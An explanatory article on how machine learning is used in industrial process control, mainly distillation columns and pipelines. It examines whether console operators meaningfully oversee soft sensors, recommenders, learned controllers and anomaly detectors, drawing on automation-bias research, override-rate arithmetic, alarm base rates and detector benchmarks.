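# Machine Learning in Industrial Process Control and Whether Operators Really Oversee It

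## How plants are controlled and where machine learning enters

Industrial process control means holding temperatures, pressures, flows and chemical compositions at the values a plant needs. Refineries, chemical plants, power systems and pipelines all rely on it, and most of it runs automatically. Instruments measure the process, and computers compare the measurements with targets and adjust valves, pumps or switches in response. An operator at a console watches the process on screens and steps in when the automatic adjustments fall short. In a plant, those screens are part of a distributed control system (DCS). Networks that cover long distances, such as pipelines, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which does much the same job.

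Engineers have fitted statistical models to plant data for decades. More recently they have used machine learning, in which an algorithm learns the relation between inputs and outputs from examples, to choose control settings and flag abnormal behaviour. The company that installs such a model usually names the operator as its overseer. How much oversight the operator has in practice depends on the model's place among the plant's other controls. A single distillation column can illustrate the possible places.

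### One column, from sensor to valve

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The feed enters partway up a tall vessel. A steam-heated exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid and sends vapour up through a stack of trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column. More reflux generally makes the top product purer but increases steam costs.

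A distillation column has to produce the right composition, but composition is slow and expensive to measure, while temperature is cheap to measure. Courtemanche's *Lecture 25b*, from a separations course at the University at Buffalo, describes the usual solution, in which engineers pick a tray where the temperature changes noticeably with composition and control the temperature there. Four other loops control pressure, steam and the liquid levels at the top and bottom, and all five loops disturb one another.

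On many columns the tray temperature adjusts the reflux. A thermocouple reads the tray, and a controller subtracts the reading from the target, or setpoint, to get an error *e*. It then computes

output = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where the three constants weigh the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. Engineers call this a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Its output becomes the setpoint of a second PID controller on the reflux flow, and that one moves the valve. The arrangement is known as a cascade.

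Delay makes the column hard to control. Poe (2016), in *How to Use Model Predictive Control to Improve the Distillation Process*, reports that a tray takes several minutes to respond to a change, and that the full effect takes anywhere from half an hour to multiple hours. Meanwhile, the integral term keeps accumulating error and moving the valve. According to *From the Trenches*, a note on column control by the consultancy Mavtech Global, operators often break the cascade when it performs badly and hold the reflux flow at a value they choose. They are overriding conventional automation that involves no learned model.

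Model predictive control (MPC), which industry often calls advanced process control, sits one layer up and deals with the delay by planning ahead. It uses a model of how each variable responds over time to each possible move. At every cycle a computer searches for the series of moves that minimises something like

Σ (predicted value − target)² + λ·Σ (size of move)²

subject to limits on valves, temperatures and purities. The constant λ penalises large moves. The plant carries out only the first move in the series, then fresh measurements come in and the calculation starts again. The outputs are usually setpoints for the PID loops below. An MPC normally includes an economic optimizer as well, as Control Global's *best practices in column control distilled part 4* explains, and this pushes the column up against its constraints, where the money tends to be.

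Model predictive control (MPC) dates from the 1970s and has always adjusted processes without anyone approving each move. The operator sets its limits and switches it off when it performs badly.

### The alarm, the operator and the safety interlock

If the condenser loses its cooling water, pressure rises beyond what the control loops can correct, and the DCS raises an alarm at a fixed limit. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that every alarm should have a defined response and that the limit should leave the operator enough time to carry it out before things get worse. Much of the response is thinking, and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes operators combining several readings, allowing for outside factors such as the weather, and predicting what each action would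 do.

A safety interlock should still act if the operator does nothing or does the wrong thing. This protective logic shuts equipment down or blocks a dangerous action when a reading crosses a limit. On the column, it might cut the steam to the reboiler. In *Control systems*, the regulator HSE treats process control, alarms and protection as distinct functions and expects the protection to be sufficiently independent of the control system.

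Unlike a relief valve, which opens by itself, an operator's response is a manual action and subject to human error, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out. HSE typically assumes that the operator of a well designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. An alarm plus the operator's response can therefore count as cutting a risk by a factor of up to ten. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. But under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims more than a factor of ten must treat the whole combination, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, the class of equipment to which interlocks belong.

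When protection layers are independent, their risk reductions multiply. Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* gives the example of an accident that would otherwise happen once a year. Five independent layers, each making it ten times less frequent, reduce it to once in 100,000 years. If most of those layers sit in one control system, all five together reduce the frequency only by a factor of 100.

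The one-in-ten figure is a planning assumption about an operator whom an alarm has already alerted. It can't be used to estimate how often an operator would catch a bad recommendation that arrives without an alarm. The multiplication is also invalid if one learned model feeds several layers. If the same estimate drives the controller, appears on the operator's screen and triggers the alarm, an error in it will corrupt all three at once.

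### Four uses of machine learning

Soft sensors have penetrated the process industries more deeply than any other application of machine learning, according to Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. A soft sensor is a model that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate something hard to measure, such as the impurity in the top product. It complements MPC by giving the MPC, or a PID loop, a number that the plant otherwise gets from its laboratory once a shift or once a day.

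Lawrence and colleagues also describe how a company builds one. A team that includes a panel operator chooses the inputs, ideally from knowledge of the process. Engineers delete outliers and gaps from the historical data, try a linear model first, and test it on data they held back. They then run it live in the DCS and compare it with laboratory results. If it performs well, they connect it to a control loop as a measuring device and hand the application over to the operator. Readings from an upset can look like outliers, so the cleaning may leave little training data from the conditions in which the operator most needs the model.

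Soft sensors are also subject to model drift, losing accuracy as the feedstock, instruments or operating conditions move away from those in the training data. Engineers retrain the model or shift its estimates toward the latest laboratory result, but fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the surveyed literature update themselves. Strange estimates are also hard to trace to a cause because, as *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) notes in a review of the field, these models capture associations between inputs and outputs but not the mechanism. The operator therefore has little to check an estimate against between laboratory samples.

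A model can also recommend settings, such as slightly less reflux or a lower column pressure. Like neural networks, the response curves in conventional MPC often come from plant data, but they are linear, and an engineer can plot and challenge them, which is much harder with a neural network. On paper, the operator has more say over a recommender than over conventional MPC, because MPC applies its own moves while a recommender leaves that step to a person.

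Learned models can also be used in closed-loop control, where they provide model predictive control (MPC) with its predictions, its estimate of the current state of the process or part of its optimization. If the learned model loses the stability it had in training, the MPC calculation can reach a point where no permitted move keeps the process within its limits.

Reinforcement learning can replace the optimization. An algorithm tries actions on the process or a simulation of it, receives a penalty for each result, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps the state of the process straight to an action (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*). MPC solves an optimization problem with explicit limits at every step, whereas a trained policy needs almost no calculation at run time. However, Lawrence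 and colleagues rate reinforcement learning's handling of constraints as immature, and standard versions lack the stability guarantees that process engineers are used to.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language model in this position. It wrote purity setpoints every five minutes for a simulated 40-stage column, with ordinary MPC beneath it. For targets away from the column's usual operating point, the accumulated error in its best results was roughly a third of that of MPC alone. When the column had to absorb disturbances, the error was about ten times that of MPC alone. In one configuration, a program simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits before letting it through, a check that an advisory system would leave to the operator.

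Anomaly detection belongs with the alarms. A fixed alarm compares one reading with one number. An anomaly detector compares many readings with what a model of normal behaviour predicts, and raises an alarm when

|measured − expected| > threshold

A temperature of 88 °C on a certain tray might be ordinary when the reboiler is running hard but very strange when the steam is nearly off. An alarm with a fixed limit of 95 °C would miss the strange case, which an anomaly detector may catch. But "above 95 °C" gives an operator something definite to work with, whereas "unlike the training data" could mean a leak, a failing thermocouple or a new feedstock. With such different possible causes, it is hard to write the defined response that HSE expects for the detector's alarm.

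### Which uses are established

In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The lead authors, CISA and ASD's ACSC (the American and Australian agencies), arranged their examples by the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts industrial computers by their distance from the equipment. Set against the column, the scheme looks like this:

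| Purdue level | On the column | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Thermocouple, flow meter, valve | A source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Flow, level and pressure controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | DCS and operator's screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with an alert to the operator |
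| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, the store of past readings | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and scheduling | Workflow and data analysis; the usual place for language models |

The agencies call these examples "established and potential" without marking which are which, so the table is a better guide to where each use fits than to how common it is. Most entries involve monitoring or advising. The table does not include soft sensors or learned optimizers that write setpoints for a whole unit.

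Lawrence and colleagues give firmer numbers for soft sensors. Of 534 publications from 2015 to 2023, 414 used industrial data, 107 used simulated data, and only 13 reported a model in industrial use. Those 13 used older techniques such as support vector machines and partial least squares, and none of the 87 publications on deep neural networks reported industrial use. The real number is probably much higher because, as Lawrence and colleagues concede, companies do not publish everything they install. For reinforcement learning, they found few trials on physical equipment, most often a set of connected tanks, though at least one commercial distillation column, at ENEOS Materials in Japan, runs under a learned controller.

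### Advisory mode and closed loop

In advisory mode, the model recommends a setting and a person enters or approves it. In closed loop, the model's output goes to the process without a person approving each change, while a person sets the limits, watches, and takes over if necessary. People use "human in the loop" for both. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes the advisory version, in which the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute the system's recommendations.

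If the operator is busy or looking elsewhere, a system that only makes recommendations leaves the process unchanged, while a closed-loop system can move a valve before anyone notices. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with systems that directly influence control.

How much a person can approve also depends on how quickly the system must act. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in power systems, matches the form of human oversight to the time available. Day-ahead planning takes hours or days, and a person approves every plan. Adjusting generation within the day takes minutes to hours, and a person approves at checkpoints. Voltage control takes seconds to minutes, which is too fast for either kind of approval, so the person maintains a range of permitted values and the system escalates when it goes outside that range. Rosenthal's five-minute cycle falls near the boundary between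 checkpoint approval and a permitted range. An operator could approve each setpoint change, but that would require 144 approvals per twelve-hour shift for one column.

### The operator's shift

One column is a small part of a console operator's job. An old rule of thumb gives each operator about 200 control loops, with an upper limit near 280. In the Chemical Processing article *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload*, consultants Ian Nimmo and John Moscatelli say they looked for the study behind the rule and found none. They argue that the number of loops is a poor guide to workload because a storage tank's level takes much less attention than a reactor's temperature.

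Little happens for long stretches. *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification* describes the operator's job as monitoring automated systems for long periods while remaining ready to intervene. Nimmo and Moscatelli add that plants often make this harder with dim lighting, poor ventilation and too much overtime. When something upstream goes wrong, a badly designed alarm system can produce thousands of alarms within minutes. Engineers commonly take ten alarms in ten minutes as the start of an alarm flood. Strobhar, a workload specialist quoted in Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, has seen console operators with three sets of procedures in front of them because three units were in alarm at once.

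*Analysing the interactions and complexities of the operations in the production area*, a study of an oil production vessel, lists both too little and too much mental work among the reasons an operator's monitoring may be late or imprecise. Control room displays do not necessarily help. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, which drew on visits to three refineries, found no system that helped operators make decisions. The systems supplied data that operators had to put together themselves.

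On a quiet night, a learned model might recommend slightly less reflux, much as it did the night before. The impurity estimate on the screen looks fine, and the next laboratory sample to check it against is six hours away. During an upset, the model's warning might be one line among several hundred. The operator has the authority to refuse the recommendation and to act on the warning, but the question is whether the operator changes the outcome when the model is wrong.

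## What separates real oversight from approval in name

An operator who examines every recommendation and one who approves them all without checking can look the same for months, because a good model gives both sensible settings. The difference appears when the model is wrong. If the operator lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change the outcome at that moment, the oversight is nominal, whatever the role is called in the plant's procedures. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

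### Rare, hard cases and no practice

The best-known explanation of how a plant ends up with such an operator predates machine learning in control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

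Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few adjustments and have it settle smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a controller do the work, the experienced operator may be a novice again. The process also probably needs unusual handling by the time the operator takes over, because the automatic controls have failed to manage it. If the temperature then starts to swing, the operator will struggle to tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

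Knowledge of the process also fades when it isn't used often. Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. In 1983 the new automated plants were monitored by former manual operators, and the worry was that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act within a minute or two has no time to do this.

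Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Plants therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can copy down a number without taking it in.

Good control can hide a fault. If deposits build up in a column's reboiler, the steam controller opens its valve further to compensate, and the temperatures stay on target. Nothing looks odd until the valve is fully open and the controller can't add more steam.

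The plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, using more variables and working faster. Even an alert operator therefore cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

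The same argument applies to advisory mode. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions personally, and gets no practice in working them out. Bainbridge points out that if the operator only passes instructions from the computer to the valve, the computer could directly drive a device that is more reliable than the operator.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" concerned conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the computer to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person could follow, even if that was less efficient. Neural networks mostly can't meet this requirement, though written rules can, so this part of the argument applies with more force to learned models than to the systems Bainbridge had in mind. The part about skill applies more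 or less unchanged, because an operator loses practice at setting reflux whether a PID loop or a neural network sets it.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from assorted studies and observations and doesn't measure how often oversight fails. It also allows for exceptions, since operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, and a plant can shut itself down where a shutdown is simple and cheap. For other plants, Bainbridge suggests a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training if managers reject that idea. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

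### Errors of omission and commission

Operators who have kept their skills can still miss a model's mistakes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on two habits that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means checking an automated system less than it warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, even when contrary evidence is available.

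Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert has come. For example, a column's soft sensor may show a normal impurity level while the tray temperatures have drifted in a way that usually means bad product. In an error of commission, the operator follows the model's recommendation despite evidence against it, such as by reducing reflux when the latest laboratory sample was already close to the purity limit.

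The mix of commission and omission errors depends on how the plant has connected the model. In advisory mode, a bad setting takes effect only if an operator enters it, which is an error of commission. In closed loop, the model has already moved the setpoint, and the operator's error is one of omission, letting the change stand. Commission errors may therefore disappear when a plant switches from advisory mode to closed loop, even if its operators are no more critical of the model than before.

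Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they ordinarily do for a console operator. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Written procedures that tell operators to stay critical are therefore a weak safeguard, and a second person at the console may be one too.

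Some of this inattention is sensible. An operator with a couple of hundred control loops can't watch them all closely, and it would be odd to focus on the equipment that gives the least trouble. But the operator is relying on the model's past record, which is risky because a record from quiet nights is a poor guide to how the model will perform in an upset.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Reading scans is too unlike running a plant for the percentage to carry over, but the study suggests that training doesn't always prevent this bias.

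### What an operator needs

An operator needs at least five things to catch and correct a wrong output: independent information, time, competence, authority and a usable alternative action. Such conditions can be fitted into the oversight process that Gaube and colleagues describe. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to step in, and intervene. They then watch the effect and repeat the cycle, as a control loop does. In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the person notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires that the person is able to act and that a workable action exists.

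| Condition | On the distillation column | Place in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | A laboratory sample, or a thermocouple the model does not use | Monitoring: available cues |
| Time | Long enough to look at the trends before the new setting takes effect | Monitoring, deciding and intervening |
| Competence | Knowing how the trays should respond when reflux falls | Monitoring: noticing and interpreting; intervening: skill |
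| Authority | Permission to refuse, with no penalty for lost production | Deciding and intervening: ability to act |
| Usable alternative | Holding the previous reflux, or a PID loop that still works | Intervening: workable action |

The match is close except on independence. Gaube and colleagues list both valid confidence estimates and disagreements between the model and outside benchmarks as useful cues. The model's own confidence estimate may help with cases that are difficult for the model. It won't help when the model is confidently wrong, because the same bad thermocouple can corrupt both the model's output and its confidence.

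Careful checking is not enough if the checks cannot reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They tested the code and reviewed its results, but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their detection rate varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. Similarly, a control-room operator might open six trend displays before approving a setting when all six depend on the same failed instrument.

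Operators can also have authority on paper but little in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines authority partly as being able to override a system without hurting one's career under a throughput metric. An operator whose bonus depends on production, and who has to explain each rejection to a manager, has less authority than the job description suggests.

Operators must also be willing to oversee the system. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, enough understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The five conditions in the table cover the first two fairly well but leave out self-control and intentions. They therefore don't account for an operator who is exhausted at five in the morning, or one who understands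 the problem but would prefer a quiet shift.

Real oversight requires a usable alternative to the model's setting, and a reject button alone doesn't provide one. If nobody has run the column by hand for years, an operator who rejects the model's setting faces a decision that nobody on shift can make well. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, suggests that lacking a real choice also affects how people see their role. Overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

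These conditions can weaken even if no one changes a procedure. If Bainbridge is right, a model that works well for five years erodes both the operator's competence and the manual fallback, so an assessment from the week of installation is weak evidence of oversight today.

The operator does not have to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers or engineers study a system's behaviour over longer periods and retrain or redesign it. Model drift belongs mainly with the engineers, who can plot three months of estimates against samples. An operator comparing today's estimate with today's sample can hardly see a slow drift. But the operator has to catch a sudden bad setting at night, because it will affect the process before an engineer arrives.

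### Why 98% acceptance proves little

Companies can easily count how often operators accept a model's recommendations. Take 10,000 recommendations from a model that is right 98% of the time, so that 9,800 are right and 200 are wrong. Four imaginary operators review them:

| Operator | Wrong ones rejected (of 200) | Right ones rejected (of 9,800) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgment | 200 | 0 | 98% |
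| Catches half the errors | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 4 | 196 | 98% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first three operators have the same acceptance rate, although one of them exercises no judgment. Even the gap between 98% and 100% is hard to interpret, because the operator who accepts everything differs from the perfect operator by the same amount as from the random one.

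The informative figure is the override rate, counted separately for wrong outputs and right ones:

override rate on wrong outputs = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

override rate on right outputs = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

A perfect operator rejects 100% of the model's wrong recommendations and 0% of its right ones. The operator who catches half the errors rejects 50% and about 1%, and the random one rejects 2% of each. Equal rates mean the operator's decisions are unrelated to whether the model is right. Nervousness raises both rates, whereas better judgment widens the gap between them. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, likewise separates how well a person tells two cases apart from how readily that person reacts.

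Neither a high nor a low rejection rate proves that operators really oversee the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about corrections and recommends also looking at the reasons for rejection, the time spent on reviews and individual cases. Review time is useful because it can rule oversight out. An operator who approves a setting two seconds after it appears has not examined the trends, although one who takes two minutes may have spent them on something else.

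Researchers who study how people use AI advice record the person's own decision before showing the advice, which plants seldom do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, explains that agreement with an AI does not show how the advice influenced the person. An operator may accept a recommendation after reaching the same answer independently, or without thinking.

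With the first decision on record, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) can distinguish four outcomes. When the advice is wrong and the person's first decision was right, the person either keeps it or switches to the wrong answer, which is over-reliance. When the advice is right and the first decision was wrong, the person either switches or stubbornly keeps the mistake. Two fractions summarise the results:

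resistance to bad advice = right decisions kept ÷ (right decisions kept + right decisions abandoned)

use of good advice = mistakes corrected ÷ (mistakes corrected + mistakes kept)

Plant settings are numbers, so a recommendation can be wrong by degrees. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) judges advice in a numerical estimation task by whether it would have improved on the person's own answer. By that standard, a recommended reflux that is 3% too high is worth accepting if the operator would have set it 8% too high. Severity also matters, because an operator who rejects a hundred trivial errors will have an excellent override rate even after accepting the one error that floods the column.

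The test is hard to apply in a working plant because someone has to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong, and when the operator rejects a setting, nobody sees what it would have done. Accepted settings are easier to judge because later laboratory samples show how they turned out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the AI to check for rubber-stamping, and asking people to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree.

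A plant may see enough small errors to measure how often operators catch them. A five-minute cycle would require 144 approvals per shift, so a model that is right 98% of the time would give about three wrong recommendations a shift. Dangerous errors are much rarer, and a plant might wait years to collect enough of them. It could insert false recommendations to speed this up, but Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate destroys the operator's trust in it. A simulator avoids that problem, but the operator knows that a mistake there can't cause an accident.

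### One real alarm in 275

Most of a good recommender's outputs are right, and the danger is that operators accept too many of them. When an alarm is meant to detect a rare event, most alerts can be false even if the detector is good.

Imagine a pipeline that leaks once in five years. Its detector catches 95% of leaks and gives one false alarm a week. Over five years that comes to 0.95 real alarms on average and 260 false ones, so

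P(leak | alarm) = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 260) ≈ 1/275

Although the detector catches 95% of leaks, fewer than 0.4% of its alarms are real. The arithmetic is the same whether the detector is a neural network or a fixed limit. Catching every leak would barely raise the share of real alarms, to one in 261. Reducing false alarms to one a month, with detection still at 95%, would raise it to about one in 64.

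Whether to stop the pipeline on every alarm depends on costs. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss that a prompt stop avoids when the leak is real. Stopping every time pays if

0.95 × *L* > 260 × *C*, or *L* > 274 × *C*

If a needless stop costs $50,000, the avoidable loss *L* has to exceed about $13.7 million. *L* covers only the damage that stopping prevents, so it excludes oil that escaped before the alarm.

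An operator can therefore act on too many alarms or too few. Over-compliance means acting on alarms when action costs more than it is worth, such as stopping the line every week to prevent a $2 million loss. Under-compliance means dismissing alarms that justify action, such as waiting for certainty when the avoidable loss is $100 million. The terms build on Meyer's distinction, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, between compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (holding back while it is silent), which is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than in the research on advice. Under-compliance happens after an alarm has sounded, whereas an omission error comes from trusting the silence too much.

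To measure how much an alarm influences people, researchers need to know what those people would have done without it. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore measured how much evidence people required before declaring a threat, first with no alert available and then with one. They measured compliance as the drop in that threshold, so a drop of zero means the alert made no difference.

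It is reasonable for operators to distrust the pipeline's detector. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right about 99.6% of the time. If leaks occur at random, there is a 39% chance that five years will pass without a real alarm, so the operator may never see a dismissal turn out to be wrong. But that operator also misses every leak the detector catches. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that many participants in simulated chemical-plant work ignored alarms that were mostly false. They judged that this could be rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". Control-room operators discounted true leak alarms in the 2021 pipeline spill in San Pedro Bay, California.

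Needless stops and spills also affect different people. The operator has to explain a needless stop the next morning and may face dozens of them a year. A spill does much more harm, but it will probably happen during someone else's shift and do much of that harm to people outside the company. An operator can weigh the personal consequences correctly and still make the wrong decision for the company and the public.

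A cheap independent check eases the conflict. Suppose the operator can compare the alarm with a separate measurement that confirms 95% of real leaks and wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms. Over five years, about 0.9 real alarms and 13 false ones would pass the check. One confirmed alarm in 15 would be real, and stopping would be worthwhile once the avoidable loss exceeded about 14 times the cost of a needless stop. However, the check would also dismiss a few real leaks, lowering overall detection from 95% to about 90%. If a single faulty meter feeds both the alarm and the check, the calculation fails and confirmation adds almost nothing.

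Where operators cannot check whether an alarm is real, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders in high-risk settings to respond to every alarm, however often it is false. Such orders solve under-compliance by taking the decision away from the operator. An operator who obeys them only passes a signal from the computer to the valve, as Bainbridge described, and an interlock could do the same job.

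## How learned controllers and anomaly detectors fail in technical tests

The pipeline detector that caught 95% of leaks was hypothetical. Researchers test real detectors on recorded or simulated plant data in which they already know when something was wrong. These tests don't include operators, but they give a fair idea of the alarms operators have to work with, including how many faults raise an alarm, how late it comes and whether it points to the right equipment.

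### From readings to an alarm

Most of these detectors learn from normal operation only, because recordings of faults are scarce and the next fault may not resemble the last. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, built several typical ones (ICS stands for industrial control system). Their neural networks take the last 50 readings from every sensor and actuator, an actuator being a valve, pump or other device that acts on the process, and predict the next reading of each. The computer then works out

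error = (measured − predicted)²

for each reading and averages the errors into a single score for the plant. To set the threshold, Fung and colleagues ran each network on normal data they had kept out of training and picked the value that only 0.05% of scores exceeded. A live score above that value raises an alarm. Engineers call the gap between measured and predicted values the reconstruction error, because some models rebuild the present readings from a compressed version instead of predicting the next ones. The comparison with a threshold is the same.

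Even a healthy plant will cross such a threshold now and then. At one reading a second, 0.05% comes to 43 seconds a day.

Averaging also dilutes a fault in a single instrument. For example, if a plant has 50 readings whose errors each average 1 in normal operation, and one thermocouple's error jumps to 16, the plant's average score rises only from 1 to 1.3. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 would not raise an alarm until the disturbance had spread to other readings.

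Fung and colleagues found a case like this in data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small treatment plant in Singapore built for research. The people running it recorded normal operation, then falsified chosen readings and commands at known times, so that others could use the recordings as labelled test data. In one test, they raised the value from a chemical sensor, which made a filtration stage shut down. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after other readings had changed. Until then, an operator would have seen a score within its limit and a chemical reading with nothing to mark it as false.

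### Faults that feedback control hides

When a reboiler fouls, the controller adds steam to hold the temperature, which makes the fouling hard for both the operator and an anomaly detector to spot. If the controller adds 20% more steam, the increase looks like the response to a feed increase of about 20%. A detector can tell the two apart only if it has learned how feed, steam and temperature vary together. The operator's screen shows the temperature on target, steam a little high, and probably no alarm.

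Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors on data with this problem. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that has been the standard test since the 1990s. The team compared results on it with results on recordings from a pilot-scale distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The real faults included clogging, overheating, failed instruments and operating errors, and the team deliberately caused any that did not occur on their own.

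They scored the detectors by F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = abnormal readings flagged ÷ all readings flagged

recall = abnormal readings flagged ÷ all abnormal readings

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The 30 detectors averaged 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no detector got above 0.718 on any of the three mixtures.

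Faults in the simulator start as sudden steps and persist. In the pilot plant, faults grew gradually, the sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier, and the controllers shifted the faults' effects from temperatures to flows and heating. The simulator may also be too easy. Hartung and colleagues cite earlier work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it.

Even 0.532 may be flattering. Between a quarter and two fifths of the pilot plant's test readings were abnormal, so an alarm that never switched off would have perfect recall and fair precision. By the ordinary formula it would do about as well as the average detector:

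| Mixture in the pilot plant | Abnormal share of test readings | Average F1 of 30 detectors | Best F1 | F1 of an alarm that is always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 |
| Poly(oxymethylene) ethers | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 |
| Water only | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 |

The comparison is rough, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that measures overlap between intervals and penalises one long alarm that covers several faults, so a constant alarm would score lower on it. Still, the average detector was not much better than a constant alarm.

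A better model closes little of the gap between simulator and plant performance. On average across the mixtures, the best deep-learning results scored 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical ones. Fung and colleagues likewise found that the size of the neural network made little difference to detection. In *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, the best F1 on the SWaT water-treatment dataset was only 0.509, although some models scored close to 1 on network-traffic datasets.

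Hartung and colleagues think plants should expect such results and not read them as a failure of the models. That seems right as a judgment of the engineering, but the operator still doesn't get the missed alarms. Faults in a distillation column also develop over 10 to 60 minutes, and a detector that waits for more evidence uses up part of that time.

### How scoring can flatter a detector

If a fault lasts for 100 readings and the detector flags one of them, its recall is 1%. For years, most researchers in this field applied a rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags any of them, so the same detector would have a recall of 100%.

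There is some sense in the rule, because an operator needs one alarm per fault and not a hundred. The trouble is that long faults are easy to hit by accident. Take 10,000 readings, of which 1,000 belong to one long fault, and a "detector" that flags 1% of readings at random:

| | Ordinary scoring | Point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal readings credited | 10 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| False flags | 90 | 90 |
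| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

If a detector flags 1% of readings at random, the chance that it misses all 1,000 abnormal readings is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An operator would see its alarms equally often whether the process was normal or abnormal.

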